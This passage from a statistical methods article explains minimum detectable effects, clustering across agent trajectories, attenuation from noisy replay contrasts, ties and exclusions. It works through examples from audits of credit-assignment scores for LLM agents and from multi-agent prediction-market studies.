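| 108 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Doubling the number of turns from 40 to 80 lowers the MDE from 0.15 to 0.13, while doubling the number of trajectories lowers it to 0.10. More turns reduce only the sampling error within each trajectory. Even with unlimited turns, 27 trajectories would have an MDE of 0.10, because the true correlations would still differ between trajectories.

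The true spread is usually the least certain input. In the same example, the MDE is 0.11 if the true correlations are all equal and 0.23 if their spread is 0.30. Subtracting 1/(m − 1) from the variance of the correlations in a pilot study estimates the true variance. If the result is negative, sampling error alone could explain the variation, and zero is the natural estimate. Ten pilot trajectories give only a rough estimate. If the correlations are normally distributed, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed value.

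Zhang's published intervals allow a rough check of the formula. The interval for implicit credit runs from −0.109 to 0.081, which implies a standard error of about 0.048. With 37 trajectories, 35 turns and a true spread of 0.15, the formula gives 0.047. The judge's interval implies 0.036, slightly below the 0.038 that the formula gives for 32 trajectories even with no true spread. The judge's correlations may cluster more tightly around their median than normally distributed values would, which would make the median more precise. The difference could also be noise, since an interval based on 32 trajectories is an imprecise measure of precision.

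If the correlations are normally distributed, using the mean over the 27 trajectories instead of the median would lower the MDE from 0.15 to 0.12, and the median would need 57% more trajectories to match that. But a few unusual trajectories have little influence on the median. Researchers need to choose between the two in advance.

### Treating turns as independent

The example contains 27 trajectories of 40 turns each, or 1,080 turns. Entering 1,080 as n in the formula for a single correlation gives an MDE of 0.09, which overstates the precision because the formula ignores differences between trajectories. With longer trajectories, this MDE would keep falling towards zero even if there were still only 27 of them.

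The error also raises the false-positive rate. Suppose researchers rank the turns within each trajectory, pool all the ranks and compute one correlation. If the trajectories have equal numbers of turns and no ties, this correlation equals the mean of the 27 separate ones. Its true standard error is 0.042, but the formula for 1,080 independent turns gives 0.031. If the average true correlation is zero, a nominal 5% test would reject that hypothesis in roughly 15% of studies.

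Pooling the raw values instead of the within-trajectory ranks also changes what the correlation measures. If one trajectory has high scores and high contrasts throughout and another has low values of both, the pooled correlation can be positive even when the score orders the turns within each trajectory at random. Pooled and within-trajectory figures can differ widely. Zhang's later replay measured the contrast at the same 172 turns in two independent rounds. The pooled rank correlation between the rounds was 0.330, while the median within-trajectory correlation was 0.600 among the 29 trajectories for which it could be computed.

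The pooled figure also illustrates how clustering can widen an interval in real data. An interval that accounts for the grouping of turns into trajectories runs from 0.134 to 0.517. The usual formula, which treats the 172 turns as independent, gives 0.19 to 0.46, which is 28% narrower. Ties may explain part of the difference.

The two-level formula does not cover a second kind of dependence, between neighbouring turns. An agent that is stuck tends to stay stuck, so both the score and the contrast at one turn may resemble those at the turn before. If each has a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring turns, the sampling variance of the correlation between score and contrast is about two thirds larger than 1/(m − 1). In the example, this raises the MDE from 0.15 to 0.17. This increase disappears if only one of the two persists from turn to turn, so researchers should check both in pilot data.

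### Bootstrapping by trajectory

Zhang computes the intervals for rank fidelity with a trajectory bootstrap. The procedure randomly draws n trajectories with replacement from the n in the study and takes the median of their correlations. It repeats this 10,000 times and reports the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the medians. Because the turns of each trajectory stay together, the interval reflects both sources of variation, including dependence between neighbouring turns, and the researcher does not have to estimate τ.

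This method is coarse for a median when n is small. With an odd number of trajectories, every resampled median equals one of the original correlations, so both limits of the interval are observed values. For 27 trajectories, the limits are the 9th and 19th smallest correlations. If the correlations are independent draws from a continuous distribution, this interval contains the true median in 94.8% of studies. The next wider symmetric interval, from the 8th to the 20th, contains it in 98.1%.

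The bootstrap interval's coverage is less predictable in smaller samples. With seven trajectories, the interval runs from the second smallest correlation to the second largest and contains the true median in only 87.5% of studies. With nine trajectories, it also runs from the second smallest to the second largest, but it contains the true median in 96.1% of studies. These percentages come from the binomial distribution, because coverage depends only on how many correlations fall on each side of the true median. Researchers can therefore calculate the coverage for their own n and report it beside the interval.

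Short trajectories make the problem worse because the correlations can take only a few values. With four untied turns, a Spearman correlation has only 11 possible values. In Zhang's later replay, the judge's median correlation over 13 trajectories was 0.775, with an interval from 0 to 0.775. The true value could still be higher, even though the upper limit equals the estimate.

The earlier simulation procedure needs an extra level for this endpoint. For each artificial trajectory, the analyst draws a true correlation from a distribution with the assumed median and spread, generates m turns with that correlation, and computes r_s. The analyst then runs the study's test on the n values of r_s. Using the real trajectory lengths is better than giving every trajectory the average number of turns, because short trajectories add more sampling error than long ones remove.

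### Answers, seeds and teams

The same two-level structure appears whenever a study takes repeated measurements within a larger unit. In Miller's formula, the larger unit is the question and the repeated measurements are the answers to it. In a worked example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the MDE for the difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With unlimited answers per question, the MDE would still be about 6.6 points.

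Ten answers to each of 198 questions make 1,980 answers per model. Asking 1,980 different questions once each would lower the MDE to about 4.2 points. Repetition makes sense when new questions are unavailable or expensive to write, but the repeated answers should not count as extra questions. Miller advises averaging the answers to each question, then computing the standard error across questions.

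Different questions can also share a source. MGSM, a benchmark of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, but they are translations of only 250 originals. When Miller grouped the translations of each original, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The 2,500 questions therefore give about the same precision as 700 independent ones.

For a claim about a training method, the larger unit is the training run. Two runs of the same method with different random seeds can produce agents of quite different quality, and testing those agents on more tasks does not show how good an agent from a third seed would be. Zhang trained agents with seven kinds of credit signal, including shuffled and inverted controls, with three seeds each, and tested every agent on 128 held-out tasks. The one-sided MDEs for differences between methods ranged from 7.8 to 36.4 points, depending on how much the difference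 varied between seeds.

With only three seeds, the standard error is large. The variation between seeds is also poorly estimated, so the test needs a wider margin. The t distribution raises the one-sided multiplier from 2.49 in a large sample to about 4.0 with three paired seeds. If the variation stayed the same, ten seeds would reduce the MDEs to roughly 3 to 14 points. A single bad run can also strongly affect the result when there are so few seeds. In one run of the inverted-credit control, 87.7% of the agent's actions were invalid because of formatting errors, and the success rate was close to zero. Zhang kept the run in the main analysis because the pre-registration had no rule for excluding it.

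With one seed per method, the variation between seeds cannot be estimated. In a separate pilot, Zhang continued training a smaller model with and without information about how each run had ended. After six updates, the difference in success was −1.56 points, with an interval from −10.16 to 7.03. This interval comes from resampling the 128 test tasks, so it covers uncertainty about these two trained agents but not about what the two training methods would produce with another seed.

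The larger unit can also be a group of agents. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) studied whether agents that trade in a prediction market can combine their private information into an accurate price. The first wave had 1,772 markets but only 12 teams of three agents. When computing standard errors for average effects, Galanis grouped the markets by team and used a correction for small numbers of groups. Galanis found the MDEs by running the paper's estimator on simulated data.

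The outcome was the log error, which is zero when the final price is right and grows as the price moves away from the truth. The MDE for allowing public comments was 0.83, about 7% of the outcome's standard deviation, and the MDE for changing the length of the market was about 2.0, or 17%. Twelve teams can be enough to detect such effects because every team traded under every condition, so stable differences between teams largely cancel out. This design does not help detect how error varies with a property of the teams themselves. For example, a rank correlation between a team's average intelligence score and its average error would have 12 points and an MDE of 0.74, however many markets each team traded in.

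Galanis also reports MDEs for the median error, which is much less sensitive than the mean to a few markets with very large errors. These MDEs may be too low because the paper's median regressions resample individual markets instead of whole teams. Galanis cautions that these models are not meant to give exact inference for clustered data.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Trajectories reduce both parts of the variance and turns reduce only one, but an extra turn may be much cheaper than an extra trajectory. Let C be the cost of collecting a trajectory and c the cost of measuring one of its turns. For a fixed total budget, the two-level formula gives the smallest standard error when the number of turns measured per trajectory is about

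$$m^* = 1 + \frac{1}{\tau}\sqrt{1 + \frac{C}{c}}$$

If a long agent run costs $50 and a judge model can score each turn for five cents, C/c is 1,000. With a true spread of 0.15, the best number of turns to score is then over 200, so researchers should score every turn of any shorter trajectory. If running a trajectory costs as much as scoring ten turns, the best number is about 23.

With replay, measuring a turn takes more runs than adding a trajectory, which is the reverse of the usual case. In Zhang's main collection, each complete turn took 15 runs to the end of the task, while a new trajectory took only one. The optimum from the formula is then about eight turns per trajectory. At that number, the 1,768 complete turns would cover 221 trajectories and give an MDE of 0.10, compared with 0.11 before exclusions for the actual 50 trajectories. This gain is small. The formula also doesn't account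 for the risk that, when many contrasts are equal, the few from one trajectory will all be the same and leave the correlation undefined. This happened in 14 of 43 trajectories in the later replay, which measured four turns per trajectory. Measuring most of the turns in fewer trajectories was therefore a reasonable choice for this endpoint.

Extra runs per action leave 1/(m − 1) unchanged, but they make each contrast less noisy, and this noise biases the correlation within a trajectory towards zero. For the same total number of runs, a study that used 30 runs per turn instead of 15 could include only half as many turns. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how noisy the contrasts are, so a pilot should measure some turns twice to estimate the noise.

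Which unit most needs repeating depends on the claim. Researchers need more trajectories from a single trained agent to show that a score ranks that agent's turns correctly. If the claim is that training on the score produces better agents, they need more training seeds, and a fourth agent would help more than 1,000 further trajectories from the same three.

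## How noise, ties and exclusions reduce power

The MDEs so far are for correlations between recorded quantities. A claim about mechanism usually concerns something researchers can't record exactly, such as how much a turn changed the chance of success. Noise and ties in the recorded values weaken the correlation, and some trajectories drop out of the calculation, so a study often has less power than you would expect from its number of trajectories.

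### Attenuation

The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from real differences and not from measurement error. If the reference (here, the replay contrast) has reliability R, and the score under test is taken as it is, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R}$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation". Spearman (1904), in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things*, proposed a correction that requires at least two independent series of measurements. Del Giudice (2024) notes that the same bias affects standardised differences between groups.

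Suppose the true correlation is 0.30 and the reference has a reliability of 0.25. The expected observed correlation is then 0.30 × √0.25 = 0.15. For a single correlation across trajectories, detecting 0.15 takes 367 trajectories, about four times the 90 needed to detect 0.30.

The formulas in the earlier sections give the MDE on the observed scale, and dividing it by √R converts it to the true scale. With a reliability of 0.25, the MDE of 0.15 in the example with 27 trajectories of 40 turns becomes a true correlation of about 0.30, if the assumed spread of 0.15 describes the recorded correlations. At the same reliability, the MDE for a single correlation across 30 trajectories rises from 0.50 to 1.00, so only a perfect true correlation would have an 80% chance of detection.

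The attenuation formula comes from ordinary (Pearson) correlations. *Correction for attenuation* explains that it applies when each measurement is a linear function of the true value plus an independent error. Ranks do not meet this condition, but the formula is still accurate if the true values and the errors are normal. In the example, the exact rank correlation would then be 0.1495 instead of 0.15. The approximation is worse for replay contrasts, because their measurements take only a few values and many of their true values lie so close together that a small error can move a turn past dozens of others.

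### What 15 continuations can show

In the main collection of Zhang's audit, with three continuations per action and 15 per turn, Zhang computed a 95% interval for the contrast at each of the 1,768 complete turns. Only 24 of the intervals excluded zero. Chance could explain even these. At 1,204 turns all 15 continuations ended the same way, which forces the contrast to zero. The 24 turns are 4.3% of the remaining 564, and 95% intervals should exclude zero about 5% of the time when there is no effect. (The 5% is only a rough guide with so few continuations.)

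The contrast was exactly zero at 69.5% of turns, but the actions there may still have made a difference. At 1,184 of these turns, every continuation failed. Three failures in three attempts rule out only success probabilities above 63%, at one-sided 95% confidence, so the agent's own action could still have been much better than the alternatives.

A nonzero contrast is weak evidence too. If just one of the 15 continuations succeeds, the contrast is +0.33 when the success follows the agent's own action and −0.08 when it follows an alternative. When some continuations succeed and others fail, the contrast can be zero only if exactly five or ten succeed. Zhang calculated that 537 nonzero contrasts would be expected if each turn's successes had fallen at random among its 15 continuations, and the actual number was 540. Some of the 540 may reflect real effects, but the total is not evidence that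 any do.

The noise is visible in one trajectory, where the agent picked up the same cloth from the same toilet four times. Zhang lists the contrast for three of these turns as +0.33, −0.17 and +0.25. The action's effect may have changed during the run, but one or two successes are enough to produce differences this large.

### Agreement between two replay banks

Zhang later replayed 172 turns in two independent rounds, or banks, each with 16 continuations for each of the five actions at a turn. Zhang then took the first 1, 3, 8 or 16 continuations per action from bank one and compared them with bank two.

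| Continuations per action in the first bank | Pearson | Pooled Spearman | Mean absolute difference | Trajectories with no defined rank correlation (of 43) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.136 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 0.092 | 18 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.071 | 14 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 0.056 | 14 |

The Pearson column gives an estimate of reliability. *Classical Measurement Errors* shows that the correlation between two equivalent measurements equals the reliability of each, so a contrast with 16 continuations per action has a reliability of about 0.74. The correlation between 3-continuation and 16-continuation contrasts should be the square root of the product of their reliabilities. This gives the 3-continuation contrast a reliability of 0.436²/0.736, or 0.26, close to the 0.25 in the example above. But these figures pool turns from different trajectories, and Zhang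 warns that pooled agreement is not the reliability of the within-trajectory correlations.

Agreement on rank order improved much less. The gap between the Pearson and Spearman correlations at 16 continuations was 0.406, with an interval from 0.202 to 0.601, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On the same turns, the original contrasts from the main collection had a Spearman correlation of only 0.063 with the second bank, compared with 0.283 for three fresh continuations per action. Some of that difference may be due to chance.

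The gap probably arises because most turns had little or no effect. Suppose a tenth of turns have a large positive effect, the rest have none, and each bank is so large that only tiny errors remain. The Pearson correlation between the banks is then close to 1, because the same large effects appear in both, but the Spearman correlation is only 0.27, because the tiny errors put the other nine tenths of turns in a random order in each bank. More continuations would not raise the Spearman correlation, because those turns all have the same true effect.

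Replay can therefore find a few decisive turns even if it ranks the full set poorly. If the claim concerns only large effects, an endpoint based on those decisive turns may have more power than a rank correlation over every turn, provided the researchers choose the endpoint in advance.

### Ties

Exact ties weaken the correlation in a different way. If a fraction t of the turns share one value and the rest are all distinct, the largest possible Spearman correlation with an untied score is about

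$$\sqrt{1 - t^3}$$

The maximum correlation is 0.82 with 69.5% of turns tied at zero, and 0.52 with 90% tied. Ties in the score itself can reduce the correlation further. In Zhang's audit, for example, the judge's prompt allowed at most one turn per trajectory to receive the lowest of the three scores.

Ties reduce power by shrinking the correlation the study is designed to detect. They do not increase the standard error in the two-level formula.

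In the two-bank experiment, the four turns in each trajectory form six pairs, giving 258 pairs across the 43 trajectories. At least one bank had a tie in 108 of them. The two banks gave the same order for 103 of the other 150 pairs, or 69%, compared with 50% expected by chance. This agreement is better than the pooled Spearman correlation suggests, but it covers only the pairs without ties in either bank.

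### The retracted correction

If noise shrinks a correlation by a known factor, dividing by that factor should recover the true value. Before the analysis, Zhang planned to divide each trajectory's correlation by the square root of the estimated reliability of its replay contrasts, then take the median. Zhang did not correct for noise in the credit scores, because anyone who trained an agent on those scores would get the noise as well.

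To estimate reliability, Zhang split each contrast into three versions. The first used one continuation of the agent's own action and one of each alternative, and the other two used the remaining continuations in the same way. An intraclass correlation then measured how consistently the three versions distinguished the trajectory's turns. If the versions disagree enough, this estimate can be zero or negative, which makes it impossible to divide by its square root.

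For implicit credit, the corrected correlation was undefined for 15 of 37 trajectories. The median over the other 22 was −0.034, with an interval from −0.295 to 0.174. For the judge, it was undefined for 11 of 32, and the median over the rest was 0.328, with an interval from −0.081 to 0.532. That interval was more than four times as wide as the uncorrected one. One trajectory's reliability was zero except for rounding error, so its corrected correlation was on the order of a million.

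The pre-registered rule used the upper limits of these intervals. If both were below 0.15, they would strengthen the conclusion that the scores did not track the contrasts. If either exceeded 0.30, Zhang would have to weaken that conclusion to "not detectable at this target reliability". The judge's upper limit was 0.532, so the weaker conclusion applied.

Zhang then tested the correction by simulation, running most of the original analysis code unchanged. The simulated data had the same turn counts as the real data and a similar pattern of ties. Under a criterion set in advance, the correction would fail if, with a true correlation of 0.30, the corrected upper limit fell below 0.30 in more than 5% of simulated studies. A check before the first run caught an error in the setup, which had treated observed success rates as true probabilities and so produced too many turns where every continuation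 failed (69.9% instead of 67.0%). Anyone who builds a power simulation from pilot data can make the same mistake.

The upper limit fell below 0.30 in 373 of 2,000 simulated studies (18.7%). Zhang retracted the corrected limit and the conclusion drawn from it, reported the uncorrected estimates as the evidence, and kept the correction only as a sensitivity analysis.

The 18.7% failure rate partly reflects a mistake in the test. The test used 0.30 as the true rank correlation, but that was a simulation setting, and realistic ties in the simulated effects lowered the average true correlation to 0.245. The failure rate was 5.0%, equal to the tolerance, when measured against the correlation in each simulated study. Zhang kept the retraction because the registered rule referred to 0.30.

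The corrected correlations should also be treated with caution because between 4.6% and 8.4% of them were larger than 1 in absolute value, which is impossible for a correlation. When the true correlation was zero, the upper limit fell between 0.15 and 0.30 in 44.7% of simulated studies, so the limit of 0.174 for implicit credit is weak evidence about whether the score has any value. But ignoring attenuation is much worse for bounding the true correlation, because the uncorrected upper limit fell below 0.30 in 99.95% of simulated studies.

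Estimating reliability separately for each trajectory from three noisy versions made the correction unstable. When a reliability is near zero, small errors in it cause very large changes in the corrected value, and removing the undefined cases changes the sample. A single reliability estimated from the within-trajectory variation in all trajectories would be more stable, although Zhang did not test this. Even a perfect correction would not increase power, because dividing an estimate and its standard error by the same constant leaves their ratio, and therefore the test, unchanged.

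### Using attenuation to plan a study

The same simulation is more useful for planning. With the parameter at 0.30, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.122, or 0.127 among trajectories with a positive estimated reliability. Ties caused the drop from 0.30 to 0.245, a factor of 0.82, which matches the maximum from the formula for ties. Sampling noise caused most of the further drop to 0.122, a factor of 0.50, which is what a reliability of 0.25 would produce.

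Together, the two factors reduce the correlation to about 41% of its nominal value. The standard error for implicit credit was about 0.048, so its MDE was about 0.14 on the observed scale and 0.33 on the nominal scale. The judge's MDEs were about 0.10 and 0.25. The audit could therefore reliably detect only moderate relationships, even though it appears able to detect very weak ones.

These conversions depend on the simulation's assumptions, and Zhang cautions against using them to infer a true correlation from an observed one. The judge's observed correlation of 0.114 is close to the simulated average for a parameter of 0.30, but its true correlation may not be 0.30, because other combinations of true correlation, ties and noise could produce the same estimate.

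A second simulation, which started from known success probabilities, estimates power directly. With a median true correlation of about 0.43, the permutation test detected a continuous score in 92.4% of simulated datasets. Those datasets typically kept 47 trajectories, more than the 37 and 32 in the real analysis, so the audit's power was probably somewhat lower.

### Lost trajectories

The realised n is the number of trajectories that enter an estimate after all exclusions, and it can differ between endpoints in the same study. For example, 47 of Zhang's 50 Qwen trajectories entered an analysis of whether the error in implicit credit follows the model's confidence in its own actions, but 37 entered the estimate of implicit credit's rank fidelity and 32 entered the estimate of the judge's.

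Ten of the trajectories lost between 47 and 37 had the same replay contrast at every usable turn, so there was nothing to rank. Five more had usable contrasts, but the judge had given the same score to every remaining turn. Of the 28 Llama trajectories, 27 entered the confidence analysis and 21 entered the rank fidelity analysis.

The table shows how these losses raise the MDE for a median of within-trajectory correlations. It assumes 35 usable turns per trajectory and a true spread of 0.15, as in the earlier check of Zhang's intervals. The MDEs are on the observed scale.

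| Model and endpoint | Trajectories collected | Realised n | MDE without losses | MDE at realised n | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, credit error and confidence | 50 | 47 | 0.113 | 0.117 | 3% |
| Qwen, implicit credit fidelity | 50 | 37 | 0.113 | 0.131 | 16% |
| Qwen, judge fidelity | 50 | 32 | 0.113 | 0.141 | 25% |
| Llama, credit error and confidence | 28 | 27 | 0.151 | 0.154 | 2% |
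| Llama, implicit credit fidelity | 28 | 21 | 0.151 | 0.174 | 15% |

Zhang reported no MDE beside the Llama fidelity estimate. All of the increases are modest, but replacing the lost trajectories takes many extra runs. At the judge's retention rate of 64%, a study would have to collect about 78 trajectories to keep 50.

Exclusions further increase the sample size needed because of noise and ties. If noise and ties reduce a correlation to 41% of its nominal value, a study needs about six times as many usable trajectories to detect it. At the 74% retention rate for implicit credit, it would have to collect about eight times as many trajectories as a study with a perfect reference and no exclusions.

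More continuations per turn can prevent the loss of some trajectories. In the two-bank experiment, the number of trajectories with no defined correlation between the banks fell from 21 to 14 as the first bank grew from one to eight continuations per action. It stayed at 14 when the bank grew to 16. Some turns fail or succeed so consistently that more continuations produce the same result.

Exclusions can also move the estimate. The failed correction, for example, removed trajectories before it changed any correlation. The uncorrected median for implicit credit was 0.019 over 37 trajectories and −0.018 over the 22 with a positive estimated reliability. This shift of 0.037 changed the estimate's sign, but it is no evidence that the exclusions were biased. With a standard error of 0.048, removing 15 trajectories at random would typically shift the estimate by about 0.04.

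Other exclusions were clearly not random. Zhang could not find four distinct alternatives at 266 of the 2,034 Qwen turns, and the model tended to be more confident at those turns. The average log-probability per token was 0.70 lower at the remaining turns, so the typical token probability was about half as large. Because implicit credit closely follows the model's confidence, excluding the 266 turns probably narrows the range of credit values. A narrower range often weakens a correlation, but Zhang's data do not show whether that happened here. For Llama, 26.8% of the turns lacked four distinct alternatives, and all the unfinished replays came from trajectories of at least 44 turns.

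Keeping trajectories that cannot supply the intended measurement can also mislead. The confidence analysis calculated the error in each credit score by subtracting the standardised replay contrast from the standardised score. In ten of the 47 Qwen trajectories, the contrast was constant, so the code set its standardised value to zero and the supposed error was just the standardised score. When Zhang repeated the analysis without these ten, the median correlation fell from 0.752 to 0.675, which is still strong.

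## Why the same trajectories settle one claim and not another

Zhang's audit found strong statistical support for one explanation of the errors in implicit credit, but it could not establish that implicit credit ranks turns correctly at all. The two tests use largely the same Qwen trajectories and have similar minimum detectable effects, but the observed correlations differ greatly in size.

The explanation is that implicit credit is too high for actions to which the model assigns high probability, whether or not they help. Zhang tested this in the confidence analysis, using the gap at each turn between the standardised credit score and the standardised replay contrast. A positive gap means that the turn's credit score is higher, relative to the rest of the trajectory, than its replay contrast. The pre-registered prediction was that this gap would rise with the action's likelihood, measured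 as the average log-probability of its tokens.

### Similar precision, different effects

| Endpoint | Trajectories | Median correlation | 95% interval | Rough standard error | Rough MDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap and likelihood, Qwen | 47 | 0.752 | 0.647 to 0.793 | 0.037 | 0.10 |
| Gap and likelihood, Llama | 27 | 0.701 | 0.648 to 0.768 | 0.031 | 0.09 |
| Rank fidelity of implicit credit, Qwen | 37 | 0.019 | −0.109 to 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.14 |
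| Rank fidelity of the judge, Qwen | 32 | 0.114 | 0.027 to 0.168 | 0.036 | 0.10 |

The last two columns are rough calculations, not Zhang's figures. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so dividing its width by 3.92 gives the standard error, and multiplying that by 2.80 gives the MDE. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how stored memories drift between language models, uses the same conversion. Its MDE of 0.033 is nearly four times the observed difference of 0.009, and it estimates that detecting a difference that small would take 10 to 15 times its sample of 172.

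All four MDEs in the table are close to 0.1. The gap's correlation with likelihood is about 20 standard errors above zero for Qwen, with a p-value of 0.0008 after a correction for six tests. The judge's rank fidelity is about three standard errors above zero, and the rank fidelity of implicit credit is less than half a standard error above zero.

The conversion makes the MDEs for the likelihood endpoints slightly too small because their correlations are so strong. The MDEs from the two-level formula, 0.12 for Qwen and 0.15 for Llama, are still far below the observed correlations.

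The effect size also determines how many trajectories each claim would have needed. With correlations as strong as those between the gap and likelihood, six trajectories could have been enough, because a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 2/2⁶, or 0.031, if all six correlations are positive. But if implicit credit's true median correlation with the replay contrast were 0.019, an 80% chance of detecting it would take more than 1,800 usable trajectories. The replay contrasts are noisy, so implicit credit's correlation with the true effects of turns could be stronger.

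For Llama, the likelihood correlation was the only primary endpoint, and Zhang reported rank fidelity only descriptively. Zhang describes the comparison between models as underpowered but gives no numerical power for either Llama endpoint. The finding would count as replicated if Llama's median fell inside Qwen's interval, which it did. The interval for a shuffled control, −0.129 to 0.084, was also well below the observed correlation.

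This criterion is better for confirming that Llama's correlation is strong than for showing that the two models are alike. With the standard errors in the table, two models with the same true median would meet it about 87% of the time, and two whose true medians differed by 0.05 would still meet it about 68%. Zhang's interval for the difference between the models runs from −0.118 to 0.095.

In other agent studies, the MDE itself varies widely between claims. Jittham pools 1,200 trials in each of two conditions and finds a difference of 12.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.2 points and an MDE of about 6. The correlation across the same study's six models has an MDE of 0.92 (explained in an earlier section). Jittham reports power above 0.99 for the pooled comparison but calculates it from the observed effect, so the figure adds no information beyond the z-statistic of 5.72.

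*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), which tests whether emotional narratives change models' approval decisions, reports a minimum detectable effect (MDE) of 44 percentage points for a single condition with 20 runs, though its formula gives 42. For all 14,618 decisions together, the MDE is 2.2 points in the text and 1.6 in a figure caption. The formula gives 2.2 if 14,618 is the total across both groups and 1.6 if it is the number in each group. The study can detect a small average effect but could miss a very large one in a single condition. Both aggregate figures treat the decisions as independent, so they are too low if narratives have different effects in different conditions.

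Sensitivity also varied across effects in Galanis's prediction markets. The minimum detectable effect for strategic prompting, including its interactions with market duration, was 1.09 log-error units, so the results rule out large effects but not small ones. The same design could not reliably detect any effect of the initial price on the mean error.

### Claims of added value

A correlation with the replay contrast does not show that a score adds anything to a simpler baseline. To claim added value, researchers need to estimate a difference. If A and B are two estimates, and r is the correlation between their sampling errors, then

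$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2 + \mathrm{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

If estimates A and B have the same standard error, SE, and correlation r, the standard error of their difference is SE × √(2(1 − r)). When r is zero, this is 41% larger than the standard error of either estimate. At r = 0.5 the two are equal, and at r = 0.8 the standard error of the difference is 37% smaller. Two scores evaluated on the same turns often share errors because noise in the replay contrasts affects both.

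Researchers don't need r if they calculate the difference for each unit and use the variance of those differences. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) does this with a pilot in which two models answered the same 100 questions. The variance of the paired differences in their factual F1-scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.0457. For the full set of 268 questions, the MDE is 2.80 × √(0.0457/268), or 0.037.

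As a baseline, Zhang shuffled each trajectory's credit scores once and correlated them with the replay contrasts. Zhang then subtracted this correlation from that of the unshuffled scores. The median of these differences, the increment, was −0.103 for implicit credit (interval −0.219 to 0.108) and 0.026 for the judge (interval −0.029 to 0.266), and neither was significant.

The same conversion from interval widths gives an MDE of about 0.21 for the judge's increment, roughly twice the 0.10 for its rank fidelity. For implicit credit, the MDE rises from 0.14 to 0.23. Some increase is inevitable, because a random shuffle has sampling error of its own and shares almost none with the real score. The variance of one trajectory's difference is

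$$\mathrm{Var}(r_i - s_i) \approx \tau^2 + \frac{2}{m-1}$$

where r_i is the real correlation and s_i the shuffled one. The sampling term is twice as large as before. With 35 turns per trajectory, this raises the MDE by 25% if the true spread is 0.15 and by 41% if there is no true spread.

The judge's MDE rose more than this, perhaps because the shuffle's noise spreads out correlations that otherwise cluster near the median. The interval for the increment is lopsided, extending 0.055 below the estimate and 0.240 above it, so an MDE based on its full width is especially rough.

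A single shuffle can also be misleading. The shuffled implicit credit scores contained no information about which turns mattered, yet they appeared to do better than the real ones. Their median correlation was about 0.04, with an interval that excluded zero (0.005 to 0.114). When Zhang repeated the comparison with 10,000 shuffles of the judge's scores, the central 95% of increments ranged from 0.000 to 0.192, so the increment of 0.026 depended heavily on the particular shuffle.

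Averaging over many shuffles removes this noise, but the expected correlation of a random shuffle is exactly zero, even with ties. Subtracting the average therefore leaves each trajectory's correlation unchanged, and the judge's median is again 0.114. A permutation test is a better way to check whether a score is aligned with the contrasts at all, because it uses thousands of shuffles instead of one. It gave an adjusted p-value of 0.0024 for the judge and 0.310 for implicit credit.

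A stronger claim of added value requires an informative baseline. Zhang notes that the judge's alignment could reflect the type of action or the stage of the trajectory. For example, a judge that gave low scores to late turns might seem perceptive if the agent usually got stuck late. If turn number alone had a median correlation of 0.08 with the contrasts, the judge's added value would be 0.034. Even if the shared errors kept the standard error of the difference at 0.036, detecting this added value would take about 280 usable trajectories instead of 32.

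We also cannot conclude that the judge is better than implicit credit just because only the judge's result is significant. Their medians differ by 0.095. If their errors were independent, the standard error of that difference would be 0.060, putting it only 1.6 standard errors from zero. Positively correlated errors would make the comparison more precise, but Zhang did not test the difference, and the two medians cover different sets of trajectories.

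### How often each test detects a real relationship

Zhang ran both tests in the simulation with known success probabilities, using 1,000 datasets for each scenario. The table gives the share of datasets in which each test detected a relationship.

| True median correlation | Kind of score | Permutation test of alignment | Test of the paired increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Continuous | 3.0% | 2.2% |
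| 0.43 | Continuous | 92.4% | 61.4% |
| 0.40 | Three levels | 89.8% | 55.7% |
| 0.80 | Continuous | 100.0% | 99.4% |

Both tests had low false-positive rates, so the alignment test's higher detection rate did not come from rejecting too readily. In another scenario, the true correlation was also about 0.80 but baseline success rates were more uneven. The alignment test detected the continuous score in 98.4% of datasets, and the increment test detected it in 73.1%.

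The alignment test is one-sided. It shuffles only the scores at turns that remain after exclusions and compares the observed median with the medians from many shuffles. The increment test is two-sided and uses a single shuffle made before the exclusions. Its p-value comes from randomly reversing the signs of the differences. Because the tests differ in several ways, Zhang does not attribute the difference in power to any one feature.

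A rough calculation suggests that the direction of the test and the noise from the single shuffle could account for most of the difference in power. With a normal approximation, 61.4% power in a two-sided 5% test implies a true effect of about 2.25 standard errors. A one-sided test would have 73% power to detect the same effect. According to the variance formula, the shuffle increases the standard error by 25% to 41%, so removing its noise would then raise power to between 88% and 94%. The simulated power of 92.4% falls within that range.

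### Recovering from a failed run

A credit score might also help decide where to intervene after a failure. Zhang tested this on 30 failed trajectories from the two-bank replay. A rule picked one of the four replayed turns in each trajectory, for example the turn with the lowest implicit credit or the one where the model was least confident in its action. Zhang then chose the alternative action that had succeeded most often in the first bank and measured its success rate in the second.

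At the turns with the lowest implicit credit, the chosen alternatives succeeded in 10.2% of continuations. Re-running the agent's own action at the same turns succeeded in 1.7%, so the gain was 8.54 percentage points, with an interval from 0.625 to 20.625. At randomly selected turns, alternatives chosen in the same way succeeded in 6.9%. The advantage over random selection was 3.33 points, with an interval from −2.083 to 13.333. The results support changing the action, but they do not establish that selecting turns by implicit credit works better than selecting them at random.

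Selecting turns by the model's confidence gave the same average differences. However, the two rules selected the same turn in 23 of the 30 trajectories, so this result is not an independent confirmation.

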